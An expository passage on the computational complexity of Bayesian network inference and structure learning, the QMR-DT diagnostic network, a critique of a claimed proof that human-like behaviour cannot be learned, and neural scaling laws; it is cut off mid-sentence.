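Bayesian networks save a lot of storage. The thirty yes-or-no variables in the earlier example need at most 240 numbers. But those numbers still define a probability for each of about a billion combinations, and answering a question can mean adding up a large share of those probabilities if the graph's structure doesn't allow a shortcut.

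### Removing variables one at a time

The basic method of exact inference, variable elimination, relies on the rule that ab + ac = a(b + c), which saves a multiplication each time. We first delete every row that contradicts the observations. Then we go through these steps:

1. Pick a variable that we have neither observed nor asked about.
2. Multiply all the tables that mention it into one table, with a row for every combination of values of the variables involved.
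3. Add together the rows that differ only in the chosen variable, which leaves a table without it.
4. Repeat until only the variable we asked about is left, and scale its numbers so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one. It rains on day 1, and we want the chance of rain on day 30. The 28 days in between have 268,435,456 possible combinations of weather, but elimination removes one day at a time. The chance of rain is 0.6 on day 2, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 on day 3, and 0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.376 on day 4. Each removed day takes four multiplications, so the forecast takes 112.

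Step 2 can still take a lot of computation, because the new table may be bigger than any of the original ones. We can work out how big the tables get from the graph alone. We connect any two variables that share a child, since they occur together in the child's table, and ignore the direction of the arrows. Removing a variable then connects all its remaining neighbours to each other, because they end up in the same new table. The width of an order of removal is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed. The treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any order.

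A chain has a treewidth of 1, since we can always remove a variable at the end. The pixels of a square picture form a grid if each pixel depends on the one above it and the one to its left. Suppose we want the probability that the bottom-right pixel is black. If we remove the other pixels row by row, we soon have a table that covers a whole row's worth of pixels, along the edge between the removed part and the rest. No other order keeps the largest table smaller, so a grid with n pixels on each side has a treewidth of n.

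| Network | Variables | Numbers to store, at most | Largest table during elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 900 | 1,800 | 4 rows |
| Grid, 30 by 30 | 900 | 3,600 | about 2 billion rows |
| Chain | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4 rows |
| Grid, 100 by 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows |

A computer a thousand times faster, with a thousand times the memory, could handle a grid with only about ten more rows and columns.

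For a fixed treewidth, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag report in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that network builders commonly follow a rule of thumb based on this, which is to give each variable few parents. The rule is not enough, since no pixel in the grid has more than two parents and the treewidth is still large. Kwisthout and colleagues also prove that no method that accepts arbitrary networks can be fast when the treewidth is large, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis is a widely held conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest logic puzzles of a certain type grows exponentially with the number of variables. A method could still be fast on a particular family of networks by exploiting some other feature they share.

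Finding the best order of removal is itself NP-hard, according to *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a summary by the French research organisation CNRS. However, simple rules often find a decent order.

### What the hardness theorems cover

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. His proof translates logical formulas into networks, but the earlier wedding problem works just as well. Each of the 60 guests becomes a variable whose value is one of the three tables, chosen uniformly at random. Each pair who must not sit together gets a variable that is true if they are at different tables, and a final variable is true if all of those are true. (A chain of variables with two parents each can do this without a huge probability table.) The probability that the final variable is true is the number of acceptable seating plans divided by 3⁶⁰, so if it is above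 zero, a plan exists. Anyone who could compute such probabilities quickly for every list of forbidden pairs could solve the wedding problem quickly, and could even count the solutions.

We could approximate the answer by simulating 10,000 random seatings and counting the acceptable ones, which would normally give the probability to within a percentage point. Kwisthout explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the number of simulations needed depends only on the error we allow, not on the size of the network. But the estimate would be useless for a difficult wedding, because it would almost certainly be zero whether or not an acceptable plan existed.

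Once some variables are observed, even approximating probabilities to within a fixed error can be hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no fast method can guarantee an error below one half for every conditional probability, unless every problem in the class NP also has a fast method. This holds even if only one variable is observed and each variable has at most three parents.

We can see why by adding a fair coin toss and an alarm to the wedding network. If the coin lands heads, the alarm goes off when the random seating is acceptable. If it lands tails, the alarm goes off with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose we hear the alarm. If there is no acceptable plan, the coin must have landed tails. If there is at least one, the random seating had a chance of at least 1 in 4 × 10²⁸ of being acceptable, which is far more than 10⁻⁴⁰, so the coin almost certainly landed heads. The probability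 of heads given the alarm is therefore either 0 or very nearly 1, and we could work out whether an acceptable plan exists even from an estimate that is off by 0.49.

These are worst-case results. Suermondt and Cooper (1991), in *A Combination of Exact Algorithms for Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, note that Cooper's theorem allows any type of network and any set of observed variables. They add that inference takes time proportional to the number of variables when at most one path connects any two variables and each variable has a limited number of parents, children and values.

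The proofs also depend on certainties or near-certainties. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, note that their earlier theorem holds for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They found a fast randomized method for networks without such extremes. It requires that, for every value of every variable, the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability it can have, depending on its parents, stays moderate. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, concludes that determinism is the main obstacle to fast inference, because near-certain links allow a logic puzzle to be built into a network.

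This exception is real but narrow. It doesn't cover the pavement network, which has extreme probabilities because the pavement is never wet without rain or the sprinkler and always wet with both. Much everyday knowledge involves similar extremes. Kwisthout adds that the number of observed variables must also be small, since otherwise the problem is NP-hard even if no probability is extreme.

### Learning the graph from data

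Filling in the tables is easy if the graph is known and the data record every variable, because the learner only has to count, as in the spam filter. Finding the graph is harder, because even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles.

In 1996 David Chickering proved that finding the graph with the best score is NP-hard, even if no variable may have more than two parents. His proof used a contrived scoring rule and a data set with a single record, so learning could still have been easy with plenty of data. Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2003) ruled this out in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*. They assumed that the learner has access to the true distribution, as if it had unlimited data, and only has to find the simplest network that represents it exactly. The problem is still NP-hard, even if an oracle instantly answers any question about which variables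 are independent, or if each variable may have at most three parents.

Learning a Bayesian network's structure is easy in some cases. If we know an order in which causes come before effects, and some graph captures the independences among the variables exactly, a greedy search that adds and then removes parents finds the best network. Chickering and his colleagues thought these assumptions were unlikely to hold in most real situations. Greedy searches still often do well in practice, but learning networks with thousands of variables has remained difficult.

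Training neural networks is also NP-hard in the worst case, but people got around that by making the networks larger than necessary. This doesn't work for Bayesian networks with full tables. In a network of yes-or-no variables, each extra arrow into a variable doubles the size of its table, spreads the data more thinly and may increase the treewidth, so adding arrows to make a network easier to fit can make inference harder.

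### A network of 534 diseases

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was a diagnostic program for internal medicine that ranked diseases by heuristic scores. *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1990) turned QMR's knowledge base into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. The network has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings (symptoms, signs and test results) and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings.

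A finding has ten parents on average, and a full table for ten parents has 1,024 rows. The builders avoided such tables with a "noisy-OR", which assumes that each disease causes the finding independently of the others. A finding with k parents then needs k numbers instead of 2ᵏ. If one disease causes fever with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, a patient with both has no fever with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

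Those numbers came from the expert judgement of QMR's developers, who had graded how often each disease produces each finding on a scale from 1 to 5. One of them, Randolph Miller, translated the grades into probabilities of 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. The builders took the prior probabilities of the diseases from records of 192,000 hospital patients. Only about 60% of the disease names closely matched those in the records, and they adjusted obvious outliers by judgement. They also assumed that diseases occur independently and that findings are independent once the diseases are known, although they knew this was sometimes false.

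They tested the network on 23 written cases, each with one correct diagnosis. QMR-DT ranked the right disease first in 12 cases and among the top five in 18, while the original QMR did so in 11 and 21. The difference was not statistically significant. In one case, QMR-DT ranked the correct diagnosis, thyroid cancer, 57th. Oral contraceptives had raised the patient's level of a thyroid hormone, but the network had no arrow between these two findings, so it treated the hormone level as evidence for another disease. QMR also lacked this link, but it ranked the cancer second because its scoring penalised the unexplained finding less.

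#### Why the calculation is so large

Applying Bayes' rule directly would mean adding up 2⁵³⁴ combinations of diseases. Findings that are absent are no problem, because the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor for each disease. The probability that it is present is 1 minus such a product. With two findings present, we have to multiply out

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

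which gives four products, and each further finding doubles the number. David Heckerman's Quickscore, an exact method designed for this network, takes advantage of the cheap absent findings but still has to deal with this doubling.

In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (1999) worked with 48 difficult hospital cases. The median case had 36 findings present, and the largest had 61. General methods based on treewidth were impractical because the largest group of variables that had to share a table had a median size of 151.5 variables, which would require about 4 × 10⁴⁵ rows. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case.

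A modern graphics processor could handle the median case in seconds, if we ignore the rounding errors that make Quickscore inaccurate on large cases. By a rough count, the median case needs 69 billion products with about 600 factors each, or 4 × 10¹³ multiplications. The case with 61 findings would take over 30 million times as long. So computing power was a limit for ordinary cases, but for the largest ones a better method would help far more than a faster computer.

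#### How people coped

Shwe and his colleagues used a sampling method called likelihood weighting. The program simulates many patients at random from the network, keeps the observed findings fixed, and weights each patient by how probable those findings are given that patient's diseases. Otherwise, it would have to discard the vast majority of simulated patients because their findings would not match. The method worked well enough on the simple written cases but poorly on the hospital cases, where even improved versions could give different answers from one long run to the next.

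Jaakkola and Jordan instead used a variational method, which replaces a difficult calculation with an easier one and adjusts it to match the original as closely as possible. In the noisy-OR, each disease a patient has adds a fixed amount to a total x, and the finding is present with probability 1 − e^(−x). The logarithm of this probability is a curve that bends downwards, so any tangent lies above it except where the two touch. Replacing the curve with a tangent turns the probability into a product with one factor per disease, which is as easy to compute with as the probability of an absent finding. The result is an upper bound, and the program adjusts the tangents to make it as low as possible. The program uses the exact probabilities for the findings where this approximation works worst.

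On the four cases small enough to check, the exact calculation took 26.9 seconds on average. The variational approximation took 0.11 seconds with eight findings treated exactly. A doctor looking for the 20 most likely diseases would have found them all in the top 23 of its list. On 24 of the harder cases, the doctor would have had to read the top 30 of its list, compared with the top 70 of the list from a sampler that ran thirty times as long.

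These last figures are less certain because nobody knew the right answers. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated them from long sampling runs and used only the cases where the estimates roughly agreed with the bounds from their own method. For the other 24 cases, they had no reliable estimates to compare their results with. Their method can also give guaranteed limits on the probability of each disease, but over all 48 cases nearly half of these limits were too wide to give any information.

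A third method, loopy belief propagation, repeatedly passes messages between neighbouring variables, each message summarising the evidence on one side. The results are exact if the graph has no loops. Otherwise, evidence can travel round a loop and be counted twice. The method has still been very successful in turbo codes, which correct transmission errors in mobile phone networks. Decoding them amounts to loopy propagation in a large Bayesian network.

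Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested whether this success would carry over. In a network for monitoring intensive-care patients and in two artificial networks, the messages settled after about 9 to 15 rounds, and the answers were close to the exact ones. In QMR-DT, on the same four small cases, nearly all the probabilities kept jumping between two values, and the average of the two was usually wrong. Damping the jumps often made the messages settle, but sometimes on quite inaccurate answers. Part of the cause was that most of the diseases are rare, with prior probabilities of around 1 in 1,000. When the experimenters kept the same graph but replaced these priors with random values between 0 and 1, the messages settled on good answers in all four cases. The graph alone therefore does not determine whether the messages settle.

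### Whether approximation is enough

Approximating Bayesian inference does not in general make it tractable, according to Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. Many cognitive scientists model human thinking as Bayesian inference, and they often answer the objection that this is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. The paper's example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of hypotheses that best accounts for the observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable as the best. In their view, approximate methods run fast in practice because people try them on inputs for which the problem happens to be easy, so a model of the mind should state which inputs those are, for instance networks of small treewidth.

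Approximate inference is also subject to worst-case hardness theorems, but it can still achieve a lot. Jaakkola and Jordan warned against reading the theorems as proof that exact and approximate inference are "equally hard". They compared inference to the mechanics of solids and fluids, where engineers can rarely solve the equations exactly but routinely get good approximations. Their results support this view. Their method ranked diseases fairly well in QMR-DT despite the network's enormous treewidth, so small treewidth is evidently not the only property that makes a network manageable.

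The two positions are compatible, since they differ mostly on whether one has to identify the easy cases in advance. That seems a reasonable demand to make of a theory of the mind. An engineer can simply test a method on realistic cases, although this is difficult when nobody can compute the right answers, as QMR-DT shows. The theorems alone do not support premise 2 of the argument about general intelligence, since people presumably do not solve the worst cases either. The stronger evidence is practical. Specialists took years to get good answers from a single large network, and what they learned carried over only partly to other networks.

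### A fixed list of variables

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayesian network can only represent what its variables express. QMR-DT, for example, has a variable for each of 534 diseases in one patient, but none for a sister who might have infected that patient. It also has no way to add a disease that its builders left out.

Logicians would call such a network propositional, meaning that it can represent particular statements but not general ones that begin with "for all" or "there is". For example, it can't express that every person has a mother. We could add a variable for each ordered pair of the 60 wedding guests, to represent whether the first is the second's mother, but these 3,540 variables would not cover a 61st guest or the mothers who were not invited. Stuart Russell illustrates the difference in length with the rules of chess, which take about one page in a logic with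 general statements and around 100,000 pages in a propositional one.

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses this limit to argue against the popular idea that probability theory generalises logic and is therefore a complete theory of rational thought. He argues that it extends only propositional logic, and that combining probabilities with "for all" and "there is" takes additional machinery that probability theory does not supply. Constantin relies on this point in her argument about concepts. Chapman is right about Bayesian networks with a fixed list of variables, but the additional machinery exists, at least in theory. In 1964 Haim Gaifman showed how to assign probabilities consistently to statements with "for all" and "there is".

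Russell and his colleagues developed a practical version, which they call open-universe models. A radar operator sees blips on a screen but doesn't know how many aircraft there are, which blips are noise, or whether two blips come from the same aircraft. An open-universe model generates such a scene by drawing the number of aircraft at random, then a path for each, and then the blips. Inference works backwards from the blips and can identify an aircraft nobody had listed. NET-VISA, a model of this type, detects earthquakes and explosions for the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. In tests it missed roughly 60% fewer events than the automatic system it was meant to replace.

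Probabilistic programs extend the idea by using ordinary computer programs that also make random choices. They can therefore contain loops, create new objects and describe any random process that a computer can simulate. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used one that composes handwritten characters from pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, the program picked out another example from 20 candidates with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people.

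Probabilistic programs can therefore express general statements and unknown objects, but inference becomes even harder. In 2011 Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that for some programs no algorithm can compute the conditional probabilities, however long it runs. Someone also still has to write the program. Lake and his colleagues had to know that people write characters in strokes, just as QMR's developers had to know medicine.

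### Neural networks trained to do the inference

The methods above start a new calculation for each question. Researchers can instead train a neural network to answer the questions directly, so that most of the computation happens only once, during training.

Suppose we simulate many days from the tables in the pavement example. For each day, the neural network receives the state of the pavement and outputs a probability of rain. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. It rained on 49% of the simulated days with a wet pavement, and the average penalty for those days is lowest if the network's output is exactly 49%. A network that minimises the penalty therefore gives the Bayesian answer, although nobody calculated it.

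In 2001 Quaid Morris did this for a network of the same type and size as QMR-DT, with over 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, and the trained neural network did well against the best approximate methods of the time. Randomly simulated patients have few findings, while the records of real patients mostly list the findings that are present. Training on random simulations alone would therefore include few cases like the real ones, so Morris built a simple version of this recording bias into the simulation.

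Prior-fitted networks, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply the same technique to learning itself. Each training example is an entire invented data set. The network receives most of the rows with their answers and has to predict the answers for the rest. To predict as well as possible, it has to consider every process that might have produced the data, in proportion to its probability. This calculation is why full Bayesian learning takes so much computation, but here a transformer does it in a single pass, without changing its weights.

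The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as spreadsheets. It is trained on data generated from millions of random graphs. These graphs are closely related to Bayesian networks, since they have no cycles and each variable depends on its parents. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that a new version outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. A version released that November handles 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

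This is consistent with the hardness theorems. A trained network does a fixed amount of computation for an input of a given size, so it almost certainly answers some questions badly, and the rigged wedding would be a good place to look for them. It is accurate on inputs like those it was trained on. In a sense, the designers meet Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's demand by restricting the inputs, but they do so with a program that generates examples, and nobody can say what property of the examples makes them easy.

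People who want fast predictions with sensible probabilities can now get them from a neural network such as TabPFN, which uses graphs only to produce its training data. But TabPFN does not return a graph or probability tables that a doctor could check and correct. Explicit Bayesian networks are still useful in areas such as forensic science and engineering safety, where people need to examine and dispute each assumption, and where the networks are often small enough for exact inference.

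Neural networks can also provide the structure that used to come from experts. In 2025 Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of sports contests and had it write a small probabilistic program for each one. They then used a standard inference method to run the programs. The answers were closer to people's judgements than those the language model gave by itself. Each program contained only what seemed relevant to the question, which kept the inference manageable. No one knew how to program a computer to pick out what is relevant, but the language model had learned to do it from text.

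## A claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned

The theorems about neural networks and Bayesian networks each concern particular methods, so a designer can hope to avoid them by choosing another method. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no method, present or future, can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time. The paper calls this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who has perfect data and can freely use any learning method.

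### The learning problem

A situation is a string of n bits, which encodes everything relevant about it, and a behaviour is another string of bits. In each situation s, people might show some of the possible behaviours B but not others, and Bₛ is the set of those they might show. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as needed from a distribution D. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

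P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 20 of them are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 2% of the time. The program has to exceed this rate by a non-negligible margin ε(n), which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. With n = 10,000 and d = 1, a success rate of 2.01% is enough. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is also non-negligible.

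Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately simplify the task by assuming that human behaviour comes from some computation, so a suitable program exists. They argue that if the task is still intractable, it must be even harder for real engineers, who have messy data and higher standards.

### The reduction

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of random n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit k. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

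1. Some efficient program of size at most k gives the right label every time.
2. No program of size at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case applies. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin in the second case is less than one in 10³⁰.

The two cases can be very hard to tell apart, even though they are opposite extremes. Suppose each label is the first bit of the string's encryption under a secret key. A short program that contains the key gets every label right, but to anyone without the key the labels look like coin tosses. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) settled a long-open question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this proof for the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance.

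They then suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method M and use it as follows:

1. Give M the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K = k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

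If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance after enough attempts. If none exists, no program of that size can noticeably beat chance. Detecting a margin of one in 10,000 takes roughly 100 million test samples, but this number grows only as n², so the procedure still counts as fast. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which is widely conjectured to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist.

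### What they conclude about present AI

Every existing AI system was built in a feasible time, so by this reasoning none of them can have solved the learning problem. Van Rooij and colleagues call these systems "decoys". They attribute the systems' apparent successes to lenient testing, and cite studies in which systems that seemed human-like no longer did under closer testing. They also reject building a mind one capacity at a time, because putting the pieces together would be another fast way to get the whole.

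The claimed proof doesn't support the argument that the limit is understanding. According to the proof, Ingenia would fail with any method, even one based on a complete theory of intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this consequence. They want researchers to use computational ideas to develop theories of the mind, and to give up trying to build a mind.

Some of these conclusions would be too strong even if the theorem applied to human behaviour. For example, they write that AI systems will remain wrong in exponentially many situations. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that is right in 99.9999% of them is still wrong in about 10²⁹⁵.

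Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that present systems fail to beat chance by the required margin. This is hard to believe of a language model, which usually produces something a person could have written, even though nearly all strings of a hundred letters are gibberish. The theorem cannot settle the matter, because it is about n growing without limit and gives no size at which the difficulty begins. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes it unclear what evidence would count against them.

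### Two distributions with one name

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a more basic problem. The letter D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

This breaks the first step of the reduction, which gives M the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance. These strings need not resemble anything people do, so a method that learns human behaviour well could fail completely on the encrypted labels. The procedure would then wrongly answer that no perfect program exists, but this would not produce a contradiction, so M could still exist.

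The proof does work if M has to succeed on every distribution, which is how the paper's appendix defines the task. This requirement is normal in learning theory: Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* notes that the standard model requires a learner to cope with every function in a class and every distribution of examples. But the theorem is then about learning arbitrary efficient functions and has no special connection to people. Theorists have believed such learning to be infeasible since Leslie Valiant founded the theory of learnability in 1984.

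Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks have been able to classify well since 2012. No step of the proof uses any fact about human behaviour, so every step still works if we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout. The proof would therefore show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. It would show the same for learning whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which only requires finding one threshold.

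The wedding problem shows the same error in a simpler form. Seating guests at three tables is NP-hard, but with two tables it is easy. The planner seats one guest, puts everyone who must avoid that guest at the other table, and repeats this until everyone has a seat or two enemies end up together. It would be a mistake to call a two-table wedding intractable because seating problems in general are NP-hard. Guerzhoy makes this point with logic puzzles, which are NP-hard in general but easy if each condition mentions only two variables.

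Ingenia's problem is easier than the one engineers have because the data are perfect, but harder because it requires handling every possible distribution. The theorem therefore does not set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

To prove the original claim, someone would have to translate Perfect-vs-Chance, or another hard problem, into the problem of learning actual human behaviour. This requires a mathematical definition of "human-like", and nobody has one. Human behaviour is also highly structured, since people mostly produce grammatical sentences and chess players make legal moves. This counts against the possibility, which Guerzhoy considers, that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary for the existing proof to work.

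Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. If someone encrypts messages by hand, human behaviour includes encryption, and at least that part of it seems impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such algorithms, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. If the data leave out both the written steps and the secret key, the learner will fail, but so would a person, and the failure is of little interest. Many algorithms that people carry out also exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

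#### Inductive bias

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems, which concern learning when nothing is known about the problem, show why. Suppose a learner knows the labels of seven of the eight possible three-bit strings. Two labellings fit this evidence, one with a 0 for the last string and one with a 1. If all labellings are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. The same is true of longer strings, so averaged over all labellings, every learner does exactly as well as a coin toss on new cases. A learner can do better only through an inductive bias that favours some labellings over others, and it does worse wherever the favoured ones are wrong.

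The first networks to do well on ImageNet were convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of a picture. Their designers assumed that a pattern, such as an edge, is equally useful to detect wherever it appears. That assumption helps with photographs but not with encrypted labels. A proof that no learner can succeed on arbitrary data therefore does not rule out a learner that succeeds on photographs or on human behaviour.

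Ingenia's task is easier than the one in the no-free-lunch theorems, because a program of limited size produces the data. If a perfect program of at most 1,000 bits exists, Ingenia could list all programs up to that length and cross out each one that gets an example wrong. About 70,000 examples would almost certainly eliminate every program with an error rate above 1%, but the list would contain about 10³⁰¹ programs, too many to check. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes problems of this type, in which learning takes too long however much data the learner has. An inductive bias helps here by changing the order of the search. A learner that tries the right kind of program first can finish early, although the worst case is as bad as before.

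Guerzhoy points out only that no one has proved it impossible to find a suitable bias for general intelligence. He allows that nobody may ever find one.

#### The response so far

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem that year in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without addressing his objection. Guerzhoy discusses one possible defence of the proof, that it allows only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This condition excludes very little, since the encrypted labels and even random gibberish meet it.

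The claim is easier to defend in the more careful form given by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature. Its report on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification matters because an inductive bias is such an assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. But they require anyone who calls it inevitable to have a fast procedure that provably finds it, a standard few engineering predictions could meet.

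### When worst-case arguments apply

A worst-case theorem is evidence that a particular task is infeasible only if the task includes the hard cases. Cryptographers ensure this by choosing problems that are hard for nearly every key. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits people expected from fast solutions to NP-hard problems, while cryptographic codes remain secure. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. Complexity theory matters in practice for problems that people have deliberately made hard, but nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to imitate.

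Dean and Naibo (2024) make a similar argument about mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. They argue that finding proofs will remain inherently difficult for computers, partly because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it follows from the axioms. They discount AI's successes up to then as brute-force searches, which could settle only statements that a finite search can confirm. But mathematicians want answers to particular questions, and the lack of an algorithm that works for every statement does not show how hard any one statement is to prove.

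### Evolution and childhood

Human behaviour exists, so some physical process must have produced it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks producing creatures with human-level language is intractable. That view normally depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. Either the conjecture is false, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, without which we would not be here to discuss it. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt the conjecture.

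This is a good reply to the broad claim that creating human-level minds is intractable, but a weaker one to the theorem, which concerns matching given behaviour from samples. Making something can be far easier than copying it. For example, it can be practically impossible to work out someone's encryption key from their encrypted messages, even though anyone can choose a random key instantly. The evolution of people required no understanding and no samples of human behaviour to match. But it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so it does not show that engineers could do the same with the resources they have.

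A child's task is closer to Ingenia's. Children see what other people do in various situations and learn to behave similarly within about twenty years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no method can learn human behaviour in a feasible time. But children also learn by trying things and being corrected, and they start with the same kind of brain as the people they learn from. Their success shows that a suitable inductive bias exists, but not whether engineers can find one, or whether a general-purpose network with enough data could learn human-like behaviour with a much weaker bias.

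## Scaling laws: the measured reply

The theorems about neural networks concern particular tasks, worst cases or arbitrary data, and they don't predict how well a network of a given size will do on ordinary text. In the late 2010s researchers began to measure this. They trained networks of increasing size, recorded how the error fell, and used the trend to predict the error of larger ones. The fitted formulas, called scaling laws, relate a network's error to its size, training data and compute. They are the closest thing to the analysis Papert found missing in 1988, though they come from experiment rather than theory.

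### How to obtain a scaling law

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, the penalty from the rain example, where p is now the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%.

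1. Train many small networks with different numbers of weights N and training tokens D, and record the final loss of each. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the network runs and four more in the backward sweep, so the compute C is about 6ND.
2. Plot the loss against size, data or compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the points form a straight line, the loss follows a power law, which means that ten times the compute always multiplies the loss by the same factor.
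3. Extend the line to a much larger network, and write down the prediction before training it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with networks of 768 to 1.5 billion weights. They found one power law for each resource, which holds when the other resources are plentiful:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

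In the last formula, the unit of compute is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The design of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers.

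These formulas cannot hold at every scale, because they approach a loss of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected them to break down at or before 10¹² weights and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They also concluded that most extra compute should go into adding weights. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from only about 300 billion tokens.

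Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks and concluded that weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had reduced the step size η on the same schedule in every run, which distorted the results of the shorter runs, and most of their networks were very small. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with three terms:

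L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, the second term comes from the limited size of the network, and the third from its limited training. They predicted that, with the same compute, a network a quarter of Gopher's size trained on over four times the data would perform better. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

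The recommendation was sound, but the published constants were not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to inflate the data term by about 13%. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original fit even implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla had 20. The corrected fit gives about 20:

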